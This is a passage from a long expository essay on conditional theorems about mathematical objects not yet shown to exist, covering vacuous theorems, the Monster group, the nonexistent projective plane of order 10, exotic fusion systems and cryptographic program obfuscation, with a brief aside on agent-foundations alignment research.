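# The research value of conditional results about mathematical objects not yet shown to exist

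## What a theorem about an unproved object tells us

A conditional result is a proved statement of the form "if an object with these properties exists, then this follows". The proof can be complete even when nobody knows whether such an object exists. Complexity theorists, cryptographers and physicists often prove such results, as do researchers in agent foundations, who study idealised agents mathematically in order to understand and align powerful AI.

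The unproved "if" part of a conditional theorem is the existence assumption, the claim that some object meets a stated list of requirements. A body of research whose main results share one such assumption is a conditional programme. Years of work can then depend on that assumption, which may eventually be proved, disproved, or settled in a less clear-cut way, such as by showing that the object exists but no computer could find it in time.

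### True statements about nothing

Write A for the list of requirements and P for the conclusion. A conditional result then has the form

for every X, if X satisfies A, then P(X).

Refuting a theorem of the form "for every X, if X satisfies A, then P(X) is true" requires a counterexample, an X that satisfies A but for which P(X) is false. If nothing satisfies A, there is no counterexample, so the theorem is true. Logicians call such a theorem vacuous, meaning that it is true only because nothing satisfies its assumption. The opposite statement, "for every X, if X satisfies A, then P(X) is false", is then true for the same reason. The two statements contradict each other only if some X satisfies A. An object that satisfies A is called a witness, and one witness is enough to show that the theorem is not vacuous.

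Linear algebra has a tidy example. Let X be a matrix with n rows and m columns, where n is larger than m. A left inverse of X is a matrix W for which WX is the m × m identity matrix (ones down the diagonal, zeros elsewhere). A right inverse is a matrix Y for which XY is the n × n identity matrix. A one-page note, *A Vacuous Theorem* (2024), gives the theorem that if X has both, they are equal. The proof takes one line:

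W = W(XY) = (WX)Y = Y.

Every step is sound, but no matrix of that shape has both a left and a right inverse. Johnson (2017), in *Existence of Left/Right/Two-sided Inverses*, explains this using rank, the number of independent columns in a matrix, which always equals the number of independent rows. A left inverse exists when the rank equals the number of columns, and a right inverse exists when it equals the number of rows, so only a square matrix can have both.

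The solution to *Linear Algebra and Its Applications, Exercise 2.4.15* (2012) uses the 3 × 2 matrix M with rows (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1). Let B be the matrix with rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Multiplying M by B on the left picks out the first and third rows of M, which are the rows of the 2 × 2 identity, so B is a left inverse. M has no right inverse. For any 2 × 3 matrix Y, the columns of MY are combinations of the two columns of M, so they all lie in one plane, and MY cannot be the 3 × 3 identity, whose columns do not lie in one plane.

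The note's author ends by asking whether a result can be a theorem without being true. On the usual reading of "if", this theorem is true but applies to nothing. Its one-line proof is still useful. Without the requirement that n is larger than m, the same line proves that a square matrix has at most one inverse, which students use constantly. Even with the requirement, the conclusion that W = Y helps refute the existence assumption it was derived from. If W = Y, then XW is the n × n identity and WX is the m × m identity. XW and WX always have the same trace (the sum of the diagonal entries), so n = m, which contradicts the requirement that n is larger than m.

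### The thesis about an empty class

Mathematicians tell stories about people who found out too late that the objects they were studying did not exist. In *Trivial theorems* (2008), a post on his blog The Universe of Discourse, Mark Dominus retold one about a journal that published a proof that all objects of some class have a certain property and, a few months later, a proof that none do. Both proofs were correct, so the class was empty, and research on it stopped. Dominus asked readers whether anything like this had ever happened.

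The setting is more often a thesis defence. *Journal of the Empty Set, or how to fail your defense* (2008) recounts a "perhaps apocryphal" tale from the blogger's own department. A student began by defining a kind of group with a long list of conditions, an examiner quickly proved that no such group exists, and the student failed. The computer scientist Richard Lipton, in *Definitions, Definitions, Do We Need Them?* (2010), sets the scene at Princeton. The student has studied functions f on the interval [0, 1] that satisfy |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ K|x − y|^α. The usual theory takes α ≤ 1, and the student has asked what happens when α > 1. A visiting professor asks for a non-constant example.

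No nonconstant function satisfies the condition. If the interval from x to y is divided into n equal steps, the function changes by at most K(|x − y|/n)^α on each step, and so by at most K|x − y|^α / n^(α−1) in total. Since α is above 1, this bound shrinks to zero as n grows, so the function has the same value at x and y. Constant functions do satisfy the condition, so the student's theorems are true of something, but only of constant functions. Lipton gives another example of a respectable-looking definition that covers very little, in which p is called a special prime if p, p + 2 and p + 4 are all prime. One of those three numbers is always divisible by 3, so the only special prime is 3.

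Nobody has verified any of the thesis stories. Gasarch's *A Mathematical Urban Legend* (2010) lists variants set at Harvard, MIT or Princeton, with the thesis in category theory, algebraic geometry, topology or logic. Gasarch suspects the stories are pure fiction, and Lipton hoped they were. One of Lipton's readers had heard the Princeton version at Princeton in 1977, but in that version the thesis was an undergraduate one and passed with a good grade.

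Eighteen years after first asking, Dominus reported a real near-case in The Universe of Discourse's *Almost-trivial theorems* (2026). Jeremy Alm, a mathematician at Lamar University in Texas, had said on the podcast My Favorite Theorem (*Episode 94*) that his main dissertation result was conditional, and that about four years after he graduated, a Hungarian graduate student proved that the result's extra hypothesis held only in trivial cases.

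Work on an empty class is not always wasted. A reader of *Journal of the Empty Set, or how to fail your defense* pointed out that someone may prove theorems about a doubtful object hoping to show that it cannot exist, and has good reason to be proud if their methods contribute to that proof.

### Four questions inside "does it exist?"

People who ask whether an object exists may mean any of four questions, and answering one often doesn't answer the others.

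The weakest test is whether the requirements are consistent. Bertrand Russell's set of all sets that are not members of themselves fails because if it is a member of itself then it isn't, and if it isn't then it is, so no such set can exist. Passing the test doesn't settle much, however. The requirement "a number whose square is 2" contains no contradiction, yet no fraction satisfies it, though a real number does.

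The next question is whether an object of the intended kind satisfies the requirements. Alm's favourite theorem, discussed in that episode of My Favorite Theorem, concerns a good example. A graph is a collection of dots with lines between some pairs of them. Suppose we want a graph with infinitely many dots (as many as there are whole numbers) such that, for any two finite sets of dots with no dot in common, some other dot has lines to everything in the first set and to nothing in the second. To build one, we can flip a fair coin for every pair of dots and draw a line on heads. If the two sets contain k dots between them, each other dot has a 1 in 2^k chance of fitting, and there are infinitely many other dots, so with probability 1 at least one fits. With probability 1, this holds for all pairs of finite sets at once, so such a graph exists. It is also essentially unique, because any two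 such graphs differ only in how their dots are labelled. Mathematicians call it the Rado graph.

The coin-flip argument is a non-constructive existence proof because it doesn't show which pairs to join. Alm also describes a construction, which is a proof of existence that includes instructions for building the object. The dots are the primes that leave remainder 1 on division by 4, and a line joins p and q when p leaves the same remainder as some perfect square on division by q. (For these primes, the order of p and q makes no difference.) For example, a line joins 5 and 29 but not 5 and 13.

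Another kind of existence is efficient existence, which means that a computer can produce the object in time polynomial in the size of the input. For example, the satisfiability problem is to find a way of setting n true-or-false variables that makes a given logical formula true. A program can solve it by trying all 2^n settings, but with 100 variables that means more than 10^30 attempts. Whether some program always solves it in polynomial time is the P versus NP problem. *Leprechauns Go Universal* (2019), a whimsical dialogue on mathematical objects that may not exist, calls such hypothetical algorithms "bread and butter in theory".

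The last version is approximate existence, in which an object meets the requirements up to a stated error. This is the version that matters to anyone working with a physical device or a trained AI system. The Rado graph is infinite, so no real network is a Rado graph. But if a statement holds in the Rado graph and uses only lines between dots, "and", "or", "not", "for every dot" and "there is a dot", then the share of n-dot graphs in which it holds tends to 1 as n grows. One such statement is "Every dot has a line to some other dot", which fails in fewer than 1 in 26,000 random graphs with only 20 dots.

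No finite graph has the full defining property, though, and a theorem about objects that have it does not automatically hold for objects that nearly have it. Carrying a conclusion over requires also proving that anything nearly satisfying the theorem's hypothesis nearly satisfies its conclusion, and for some conclusions this is false.

### Why alignment theorists work this way

Alignment theorists want to know how AI systems more capable than today's would behave, but nobody has built such systems yet. A theorist can instead write down requirements (for example, that the system always takes the action with the highest expected value by its own assessment, or that it can prove theorems about its own source code) and derive how any system that meets them must behave. If someone later builds a system that meets the requirements, the theorem applies before anyone switches it on, when a warning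 would be most useful.

The danger is the same as in the thesis stories, but more is at stake. A safety guarantee can be a true theorem even if no real system meets its assumption, and developers who overlook the assumption could rely on a protection they don't have. Alignment researchers disagree about whether agent foundations has a subject matter at all, given the systems that training produces.

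### Conjectures and existence assumptions

A theorem can also assume an ordinary conjecture. For generations, number theorists proved theorems that began "assume the Riemann hypothesis". The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) defines it as the statement that all the function's non-trivial zeros lie on a single line in the complex plane. Most of the theorems that assume it have conclusions about primes, which exist whether or not the hypothesis is true. Once somebody proves the hypothesis, those conclusions become unconditional, meaning they no longer depend on any unproved assumption.

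When a theorem assumes that an object exists, its conclusion is about that object. Proving that such an object exists therefore still leaves open which object it is, how hard it is to compute, and how closely anything real resembles it.

The boundary depends partly on wording, because many conjectures can be restated as existence claims. The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that no non-trivial zero of the zeta function lies off the critical line, so anyone who worked out the properties of such a zero was assuming the negation, that one exists. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the AI model Claude, proved the hypothesis in about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, which made every theorem about a zero off the line vacuous. Torres (2026), in *No. 035*, reports that the Lean community certified the proof the next day.

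Restatement also shows that a counterexample to "every X has P" is a witness for "some X lacks P". OpenAI released several hundred AI-written results in October 2026, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the number of counterexamples at 78 out of 372. One result from that release, listed in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), is a proof that Borsuk's conjecture fails in dimension nine. Borsuk had asked whether every bounded set in n-dimensional space splits into n + 1 pieces of smaller diameter, so the refutation shows that there is a bounded set in nine-dimensional space that cannot be split into ten such pieces.

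### What can become of an existence assumption

An existence assumption can end up in one of five ways.

- Someone meets it, ideally with a construction, as with the graph on the primes. The conditional theorems then apply to a known object.
- Someone refutes it. A projective plane of order 10 would be an arrangement of 111 points and 111 lines, with 11 points on each line and exactly one line through any two points. Mathematicians studied it at length before they proved that there is none. (Refutation doesn't always end the research: the usual axioms rule out a field with one element, and people go on writing papers about it.)
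- Someone weakens the requirements until an object satisfies them. No probability distribution gives every natural number the same chance, because infinitely many equal chances add up either to zero or to infinity, never to 1. Give up the rule that infinitely many chances must add up in this way, and suitable distributions exist. The old theorems then need checking, since some of their proofs may have used the discarded rule.
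- Someone removes it from the proof by finding another route to the same conclusion. The result becomes unconditional, and for its purposes it no longer matters whether the object exists.
- It stays open. As of early December 2026 nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for satisfiability or proved that there is none.

An assumption can also be settled in one sense of "exist" and open in another. For example, anyone can write a program that solves satisfiability, but whether a fast one exists is an open question.

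## Deriving properties until the object is built or ruled out

Conditional theorems sometimes settle whether the object exists. Mathematicians assume that it does and derive its properties until they know enough to construct it or have so few possibilities left that a computer can check them all. This approach led to the construction of the Monster, an enormous group of symmetries, in 1980 and to a proof in 1989 that no projective plane of order 10 exists.

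### The Monster before anyone had built it

A finite group is a finite collection of symmetries in which doing one member after another always gives a member, and every member can be undone. The 24 rotations of a cube form a group. Finite groups are built from simple groups, roughly as whole numbers are built from primes. All but 26 of the finite simple groups belong to infinite families. Those 26 are called sporadic groups, and the Monster is the largest.

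Bernd Fischer in Bielefeld and Robert Griess in Ann Arbor independently found evidence for the Monster in November 1973. *The Friendly Giant* (Griess, 1982) describes their starting points. Fischer considered a simple group with a certain large subgroup connected with the prime 3. Griess studied involutions, which are elements that undo themselves when applied twice. He asked whether a simple group could have two particular groups as centralisers of involutions, where the centraliser of an involution is the set of elements that commute with it. One of the two groups, C, comes from the symmetries of the Leech lattice, a very regular arrangement of points in 24 dimensions. The other was a double-sized version of the Baby Monster, which Fischer had proposed only that summer. The Baby Monster had also not been constructed yet. Leon and Sims constructed it in 1977, according to *A short introduction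 to Monstrous Moonshine* (2019).

Several other group theorists joined in, and they soon guessed the Monster's order, the number of its elements. They used a theorem of Frobenius, which says that if n divides the order of a finite group, then the number of elements g for which g^n is the identity is a multiple of n. (For the cube's rotations and n = 3, the nine such elements are the identity and the eight one-third turns about a diagonal.) They used what they knew about the Monster's subgroups to limit these counts, and arrived at an exact 54-digit number, about 8.08 × 10^53. Griess later wrote down a proof that any such group has this order.

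A representation of a group assigns a matrix to every element, so that combining two elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. By 1974 group theorists knew that if the Monster existed, any representation of it that did more than assign the identity matrix to every element would need at least 196,883 dimensions. They didn't know whether it had one that small. Fischer, Livingstone and Thorne assumed that the Monster existed and that it had a representation of this size, though neither had been proved, and in 1978 they worked out its whole character table. For each of the 194 basic representations, the table gives the trace of the matrix for each of the 194 kinds of element. The obituary *John Keith Stuart McKay* (2023) notes that the 196,883-dimensional representation was still conjectural at the time.

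It soon found a use in number theory, where mathematicians had long studied a series called the j-function:

q⁻¹ + 744 + 196,884q + 21,493,760q² + …

In the late 1970s John McKay noticed that 196,884 = 196,883 + 1, as Richard Borcherds recounts in *What is the monster?* John Thompson then found that 21,493,760 = 21,296,876 + 196,883 + 1, where 21,296,876 is the next dimension after 196,883 in the Monster's character table.

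A dimension is the trace of an identity matrix. John Conway and Simon Norton replaced the dimensions with the traces of other elements, and conjectured that every element of the Monster gives a function of the same special kind as j. Their paper "Monstrous Moonshine" appeared in 1979, before Griess announced the construction of the Monster on 14 January 1980. Borcherds later proved the conjectures. Nobody had used the j-function to derive the Monster's dimensions, so the match was independent evidence that the numbers described a real object.

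### How the numbers became a construction

Griess took the idea for the construction from a calculation of Norton's. Norton had worked out the traces for the hypothetical 196,883-dimensional representation and used them to count the structures that the Monster would have to preserve. Up to scaling, there was exactly one symmetric product (x, y) that turns two vectors into a number, and exactly one symmetric function f(x, y, z) that does the same with three vectors and is linear in each. Together they define a way to multiply vectors. Let x ∗ y be the vector for which

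(x ∗ y, z) = f(x, y, z) for every z.

Because f is symmetric, x ∗ y = y ∗ x. Every element of the Monster would have to preserve this multiplication, so mathematicians could look for the Monster among the symmetries of an algebra, a space whose vectors can be multiplied.

Griess worked in 196,884 dimensions, one more than the representation needs. Ronan explains in *196,884 and the Monster* that the algebra takes a more pleasing form there, and the Monster fixes the extra dimension. The group C acts on this space, which splits into pieces of 300, 98,280 and 98,304 dimensions. (The middle number is the number of opposite pairs of shortest vectors in the Leech lattice.) Griess worked out which multiplications C preserves and selected one. C is far smaller than the Monster, so the main task was to define one more symmetry, σ, and prove that it also preserves the multiplication. To do this, Griess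 had to check a long list of identities about Leech lattice vectors by hand, with every plus and minus sign correct. He said the "extra rigidity" of having to preserve an algebra made precise definitions possible.

C and σ generate a group. To show that this group is finite and simple and has the predicted order, Griess needed hard theorems from the classification of finite simple groups, the proof that the list of such groups is complete. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) presents the first computer-checked proof of the whole classification. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, produced it in 24 days. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, report that they found a flaw in one published argument during the formalization and used a different one. Constructing the groups on the list is a separate task.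 Höhn's *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (2026) does this for fifteen sporadic groups, though not for the Monster.

Griess's group satisfies the hypotheses of the earlier theorems about the Monster, so those theorems are not vacuous. The character table took longer to establish. Thompson proved in 1979 that there is at most one such group, provided that it has the 196,883-dimensional representation, but a complete uniqueness proof appeared only in 1989. *Verification of the conjugacy classes and ordinary character table of the Monster* (2024) describes the table's reliability and reproducibility as a continuing problem and outlines a recomputation that proves the table correct.

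Some of the conditional work would have been useful even if the Monster had not existed. Its predicted subgroups led mathematicians to other sporadic groups, including the Thompson group and the Harada–Norton group, which they constructed before Griess constructed the Monster.

### The plane of order 10

A projective plane of order n has n² + n + 1 points and the same number of lines. Each line contains n + 1 points, each point lies on n + 1 lines, any two points lie on exactly one common line, and any two lines meet at exactly one point. The smallest projective plane has order 2, with seven points and seven lines. A plane of order 10 would have 111 of each.

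Planes exist for every order that is a power of a prime. The first order this leaves out is 6, which the Bruck-Ryser theorem of 1949 excludes. By that theorem, if a plane of order n exists and n leaves remainder 1 or 2 on division by 4, then n is a sum of two squares. Six leaves remainder 2 and is not a sum of two squares. Ten also leaves remainder 2, but 10 = 9 + 1, so the theorem does not exclude it. In *The Search for a Finite Projective Plane of Order 10*, Lam recalls the hope that passing this kind of test would guarantee existence.

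A plane of order 10 can be written as a 111 × 111 table of zeros and ones, with a row for every line, a column for every point, and a 1 wherever the point is on the line. There are about 10^3709 ways to fill in such a table, far too many to search. In 1970 several researchers began to study the error-correcting code generated by the table's rows. Adding any set of rows digit by digit, with 1 + 1 = 0, gives a string of 111 digits called a codeword, and its weight is the number of ones in it. A single line gives a codeword of weight 11. Two lines share one point, which cancels, so their sum has weight 20.

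The geometry imposes so many relations on the number of codewords of each weight that the numbers for weights 12, 15 and 16, written w₁₂, w₁₅ and w₁₆, determine all the others. A 1970 talk on the code by Edward Assmus raised hopes that one of the numbers would turn out negative or fractional, which would have ruled out the plane at once. Nobody found such a contradiction, so mathematicians began to search for the codewords themselves.

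A codeword of weight 15 would be a set of 15 points that the lines of the plane cross in a restricted pattern, and a computer can check whether any such pattern extends to a complete plane. MacWilliams, Sloane and Thompson excluded weight 15 in 1973. Clement Lam and collaborators excluded weight 12 in 1983 and weight 16 in 1985, finishing a search that Carter had begun in 1974. With no codewords of these three weights, the formulas gave w₁₉ = 24,675 as the number of codewords of weight 19 in any plane of order 10. Proving that such a plane could have no codewords of weight 19 would therefore rule it out.

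Lam, Thiel and Swiercz (1989), in *The Non-Existence of Finite Projective Planes of Order 10*, carried out this last search. Of the 111 lines, 6 would each contain five of the codeword's 19 points, 37 would contain three, and 68 would contain one. There are 66 ways to arrange the 6 five-point lines, and theoretical arguments had already eliminated 21. For the other 45, the programs filled in the 37 three-point lines, which gave 639,624 essentially different partial tables, and then tried to extend each table one block of columns at a time. The work took the equivalent of 800 days on a VAX-11/780 computer and about 2,000 hours on a Cray-1A supercomputer. No partial table could be extended to complete a fifth block, and Lam, Thiel and Swiercz concluded "sadly" that no such plane exists.

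They called the result experimental because a machine fault could have hidden a plane. The Cray reportedly made about one undetected error per thousand hours, and they caught one themselves. But the conditional theory showed that a plane would contain 24,675 codewords of weight 19, and the search could have found it from any of them. Even if all of them led to the same partial table, a random hardware error had only about a one in half a million chance of affecting that table.

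That estimate did not cover programming errors. Bright, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *A SAT-based Resolution of Lam's Problem*, recounted the partial tables and disagreed with the 1989 figures in eight of the 45 cases. In seven, the old count was higher, which probably only wasted computer time. In the eighth, it was lower by 2,082, and the search could have missed a plane if it skipped a partial table. An independent search in 2011 had produced a total that matched neither count. Nobody can trace the cause because the old programs and data are no longer available.

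Bright and colleagues still found no plane. They translated the problem into satisfiability and used standard solvers to search. The solvers also produced certificates, step-by-step records that a separate program can check. The main certificates for weight 19 take up about 110 tebibytes, and checking them took around 33,000 processor-core hours. *Unsatisfiability Proofs for Weight 16 Codewords in Lam's Problem* (2020) describes the corresponding certificates for weight 16, which total about 1 terabyte. In 2020 the result was not yet a fully formal proof, because no computer had checked the scripts that wrote the formulas or some of the older theory, including Carter's analysis of which codewords a plane must contain.

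The theorems about the code of a plane of order 10 are now vacuous because no such plane exists, but the proof that none exists relied on them. The proof also showed that an order can pass the Bruck-Ryser test and still have no plane. Lam and colleagues noted that this was the first example.

### A group that fails and a fusion system that survives

In 1974, Ron Solomon proved that certain groups do not exist, but decades later mathematicians found that part of the structure they would have had exists independently of any such group.

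The group of rotations of the cube, which has 24 elements, is an example. The largest power of 2 that divides 24 is 8, and the eight rotations that keep the vertical axis in place or turn it upside down form a Sylow 2-subgroup. The half-turn about the vertical axis commutes with all eight, but a half-turn about a horizontal axis through two faces does not. In the full group they are the same kind of element, since some rotation of the cube carries one axis to the other. The fusion system of a group at the prime 2 records all the ways the group matches up subgroups of its Sylow 2-subgroup like this. Fusion systems at other primes are defined similarly.

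One step of the classification was Solomon's proof that the sporadic group Co₃ is the only finite simple group with its Sylow 2-subgroups. The proof had to exclude groups in which all involutions are of one kind and each has a centraliser closely resembling Spin₇(q), a matrix group over a field with q elements, where q is a power of an odd prime p. Levi and Oliver (2002), in *Construction of 2-local finite groups*, explain that the structure of such a group at the prime 2 appeared consistent. Solomon reached a contradiction only by comparing it with the structure at p.

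Dave Benson later constructed topological spaces like those the missing groups would have produced. Levi and Oliver then constructed the fusion systems, one for every odd prime power q. These satisfy the standard axioms, which hold for the fusion system of every finite group, but they are what specialists call exotic, meaning that they come from no finite group. Solomon's non-existence theorem gained a second use, proving that these systems are exotic.

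The Benson-Solomon fusion systems remain the only known exotic simple fusion systems at the prime 2, according to *Large subgroups of fusion systems and localities* (Henke and Salati, 2026). Solomon conjectured that there are no others, and *A proof of the sharpness conjectures for all saturated fusion systems* (November 2026) still lists this as a conjecture. The question matters to group theorists because Michael Aschbacher's programme aims to simplify the classification of finite simple groups by classifying fusion systems at the prime 2, and that classification must include Solomon's examples. Work on centralisers of involutions led to the discovery of several sporadic groups in the 1960s and 1970s, and *Fusion systems with Benson-Solomon components* (2018) recommends the same method for finding new exotic systems.

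### The field with one element

In *Mathematical Phantoms*, Baez (2020) calls an object a "phantom" if it does not literally exist but leaves traces in the mathematics around it. Baez considers the field with one element the most famous example. A field is a number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and its axioms require 0 and 1 to be different, so every field has at least two elements.

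Many formulas about finite fields nevertheless make sense for one element. Over a field with q elements, the number of lines through the origin in n-dimensional space is

1 + q + q² + … + q^(n−1).

Setting q = 1 gives n, the size of a set of n things. The formula for the number of k-dimensional subspaces likewise becomes the number of ways to choose k things from n. A finite set therefore looks like a vector space over a field with one element. Projective planes fit the pattern too. A field with q elements gives a plane of order q, and "order 1" gives a triangle, with three points and three lines.

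One of Baez's readers objected that his definition has something that doesn't exist performing an action. The objection is fair, and the formulas suggest a more literal description, in which a pattern that holds for every finite field extends to a value of q for which no field exists. Allowing 0 = 1 doesn't produce the missing field because, as another reader pointed out, it leaves only the trivial ring, whose single element is 0, and every vector space over that ring would also have only one element.

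Fusion systems have agreed axioms. Levi and Oliver proved that the systems based on Solomon's configuration satisfy them, so any theorem about all systems that satisfy the axioms applies to Solomon's. By contrast, mathematicians have proposed several replacements for the field with one element but have not settled on one. They can use the idea of such a field to guess results about finite sets, but each guess then needs its own proof. The two cases are linked through G₃, another of Baez's phantoms and a hypothetical relative of the well-known symmetry group G₂. G₃ comes from the same topological space, due to Dwyer and Wilkerson, that Levi and Oliver connect with Solomon's systems.

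### Why rigid objects repay conditional work

Consistency turned out to be poor evidence of existence. The numbers calculated for the Monster were consistent with each other, and the Monster exists. But the code of the projective plane of order 10 also gave no simple contradiction, and Solomon's groups appeared consistent at the prime 2. Neither the plane nor the groups exist. McKay's coincidence was better evidence for the Monster because it came from outside group theory, but it was not a proof.

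What made these questions decidable was how little freedom the requirements left. By 1982 Griess could write, relying on a uniqueness proof that Norton had just announced, that any finite simple group with C as the centraliser of an involution must be the Monster. At the prime 3 a smaller fragment is enough to recover the Monster's pattern: *Fusion Systems on Sylow 3-subgroups of Fischer and Monster sporadic groups II* (2026) reports that the Monster's Sylow 3-subgroup supports only one simple fusion system, the Monster's own. When requirements are this tight, a researcher can compute exact numbers for an object nobody has seen. If the object exists, the numbers help someone build it, and if it doesn't, they show where to look for a contradiction. (Number theorists have studied Siegel zeros, hypothetical exceptions to a generalised Riemann hypothesis, in much the same spirit.)

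Not all of algebra is so tightly constrained. Researchers have found 27 exotic fusion systems on a single Sylow 7-subgroup, and Henke and Salati consider a complete classification at odd primes out of reach for now. Baez asked whether any other subject is rigid enough to produce phantoms. A reader who looked in analysis and probability found mostly objects that had once seemed illegitimate and were later properly defined, such as the Dirac delta function, an infinitely narrow spike with area 1.

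A polynomial-time algorithm for satisfiability is much less constrained than the Monster. Its definition specifies what it must output and how fast, but not its length or method, so there is no counterpart to the Monster's order to compute in advance. Complexity theorists can therefore prove many results about what such an algorithm would make possible and still learn very little about how to write one.

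## Proving applications before the tool exists: program obfuscation

Cryptographers spent years proving theorems about program obfuscators without knowing whether a secure one could exist. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it gives the same outputs, but nobody who reads the new code can work out how. Cryptographers have known since the 1970s that such a tool would be very useful. In 2001 they proved that no obfuscator can meet the most natural definition. A weaker definition looked useless until 2013, and attackers soon broke many of the first attempts to meet it. The theorems about what an obfuscator of this weaker kind could do still held, because their proofs do not depend on how anyone builds one.

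### Why no ideal obfuscator exists

Secret-key encryption uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt, while public-key encryption lets anyone encrypt a message that only the key's owner can decrypt. When Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed public-key encryption in 1976, they had no example of it, but they suggested that a "one-way compiler" might produce one. The owner would write the secret key into an encryption program, scramble the program and publish it. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010) quotes this suggestion and lists other uses for obfuscation. For example, someone who discovered a fast way to factor large numbers could sell a program that uses it without revealing the method.

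Barak and colleagues, who first presented their paper in 2001, wanted to know what an obfuscator could guarantee. Treat a program as a circuit C, a network of logic gates. Its obfuscated version O(C) must compute the same function and be at most polynomially larger. Virtual black-box obfuscation adds that reading O(C) must be no more useful than having C in a sealed box that accepts inputs and returns outputs. More exactly, for every efficient attacker A who reads O(C) and outputs 0 or 1, there must be an efficient simulator S that can only query the box, such that

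|Pr[A outputs 1] − Pr[S outputs 1]|

is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial in the size of C.

No obfuscator can do this for every program. The proof uses two programs that share two secret strings, α and β, each k random bits long.

- C outputs β if its input is α, and k zeros otherwise.
- D takes another program as its input, runs it on α, and outputs 1 if the result is β and 0 otherwise.

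We can join C and D into a single program, with one extra input bit to choose which half to run, and obfuscate it. An attacker who has the code can separate the halves and run D on C, which always gives 1. If we replace C with a program Z that always outputs zeros, the same attack gives 0, unless β happens to be all zeros, which has a 1 in 2^k chance. The attacker can therefore tell the two versions apart. Someone who can only query them has just a tiny chance of doing so on each try, because they would have to guess α or write a program that outputs β on α. The attack works however the obfuscator scrambles C, because D only checks whether a program outputs β on α, and the scrambled C still does.

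This version of the proof works for programs that accept inputs of any length. A circuit accepts inputs of only one fixed length, so the obfuscated C may be too long to feed into D. Barak and colleagues solved this by having D give out an encryption of α and perform single logic operations on encrypted bits. The attacker can then evaluate C on the encrypted α one gate at a time, without seeing α, and D checks whether the result decrypts to β.

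The encryption requires one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that these functions exist, so the theorem establishes only that if they do, circuit obfuscators don't. But Barak and colleagues also proved that if efficient obfuscators exist, so do one-way functions. An efficient obfuscator would therefore imply its own non-existence, so efficient obfuscators are impossible whether or not one-way functions exist.

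Theorems that assume an efficient virtual black-box obfuscator for all programs are therefore vacuous. Some of the hoped-for uses fail too. Assuming one-way functions exist, Barak and colleagues constructed a secure secret-key encryption scheme in which anyone given a program that encrypts with the key can extract the key. Diffie and Hellman's recipe therefore cannot work for every secret-key scheme, though it could still work for some. The programs in the proof are contrived, and cryptographers could already obfuscate very simple programs, such as one that only checks whether its input matches a password.

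### A weaker requirement

Barak and colleagues proposed a replacement called indistinguishability obfuscation, or iO. It requires that if two circuits have the same size and compute the same function, no efficient attacker can tell which one an obfuscated circuit came from. For example, "x and (y or z)" computes the same function as "(x and y) or (x and z)", so once we pad the shorter circuit with a useless gate, obfuscations of the two must look alike. The impossibility proof does not apply to iO because C and Z compute different functions, and iO guarantees nothing about such circuits. It also does not directly guarantee that a secret stays hidden.

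If we ignore running time, iO exists. The obfuscator takes a circuit C, goes through all circuits of its size in alphabetical order, and outputs the first that computes the same function. Two equivalent circuits of equal size then give the same output, so nobody, however powerful, can tell which one it came from. But this brute-force search takes exponential time. The open question was whether efficient iO exists, and Barak and colleagues took only "very slight" hope from this construction.

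If P equals NP, a computer can find that first circuit in polynomial time. A proof that efficient iO is impossible would therefore also prove that P and NP differ. But if P equals NP, there are no one-way functions, and iO would be of little use in cryptography, so theorems about what iO can do usually also assume that one-way functions exist.

This guarantee makes an efficient iO at least as good at hiding information as any other obfuscator, provided programs are padded first. Let O be an efficient iO and O′ any other obfuscator. If we pad C to the size of O′(C), the two programs have the same size and compute the same function, so O produces indistinguishable outputs from them. Anyone who holds O′(C) can run O on it, so obfuscating the padded C with O reveals nothing useful that O′(C) would hide.

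Barak and colleagues also proved that efficient iO rules out even a weak kind of software watermark, a hidden message that a vendor puts in a program without changing what it computes. An obfuscation of the marked program looks just like an obfuscation of the unmarked one, so no detector can reliably find the mark in one and not the other.

### Turning a secret key into a public one

For twelve years few cryptographers worked on iO, because it seemed too weak to be useful and nobody knew how to build it. Both objections weakened in 2013. Garg, Gentry and colleagues (2013), in *Candidate Indistinguishability Obfuscation, Or Sell Apple, Buy Samsung*, outlined the first plausible construction. They start with shallow circuits and write each one as a product of matrices. At each step, one bit of the input selects one of two matrices, and the product of the selected matrices gives the output.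 They then insert a random matrix and its inverse between neighbouring steps. These cancel in the full product, but each matrix on its own looks random.

An attacker could still cheat, for instance by treating an input bit as 0 at one step and as 1 at a later step. To prevent this, Garg and colleagues add more randomness and encode the numbers with a multilinear map. Anyone can add encoded numbers, multiply a limited number of them and test whether a final result is zero, but the encoding should hide the numbers. Another theorem extends iO from shallow circuits to all circuits.

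Amit Sahai and Brent Waters, two of the candidate's designers, showed the same year how to use such an obfuscator. One of their results carries out Diffie and Hellman's plan. It starts from a standard secret-key scheme based on a pseudorandom function F_K, whose outputs look random to anyone who doesn't know the key K. To encrypt a message m, the sender picks a random string r and sends

(r, F_K(r) ⊕ m),

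where ⊕ adds two strings bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0. The receiver computes F_K(r) and adds it again to recover m.

If the owner simply obfuscates this encryption program, which takes m and r, and publishes it, the scheme fails however good the obfuscator is. An eavesdropper who sees r in a ciphertext can run the program on an all-zero message with the same r to get F_K(r), and then decrypt the ciphertext.

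Sahai and Waters added a pseudorandom generator G, which stretches a random seed of λ bits into 2λ random-looking bits. The published program takes m and r, computes t = G(r) and outputs

(t, F_K(t) ⊕ m).

The eavesdropper now sees t but cannot work back to r. The owner can still decrypt with K.

The program contains K, though, and iO does not guarantee that K stays hidden. The security proof therefore uses a punctured key K{t*}, which computes F_K on every input except t*. F_K(t*) looks random even to someone who holds K{t*}. Cryptographers already knew how to make such keys. In a 1980s construction by Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, K is at the root of a binary tree, and a pseudorandom generator turns each string into two child strings. The bits of t determine whether to go left or right at each level until the path ends at F_K(t). The punctured key consists of the strings that branch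 off the path to t*. Anyone can use these strings to compute F_K on all the other inputs.

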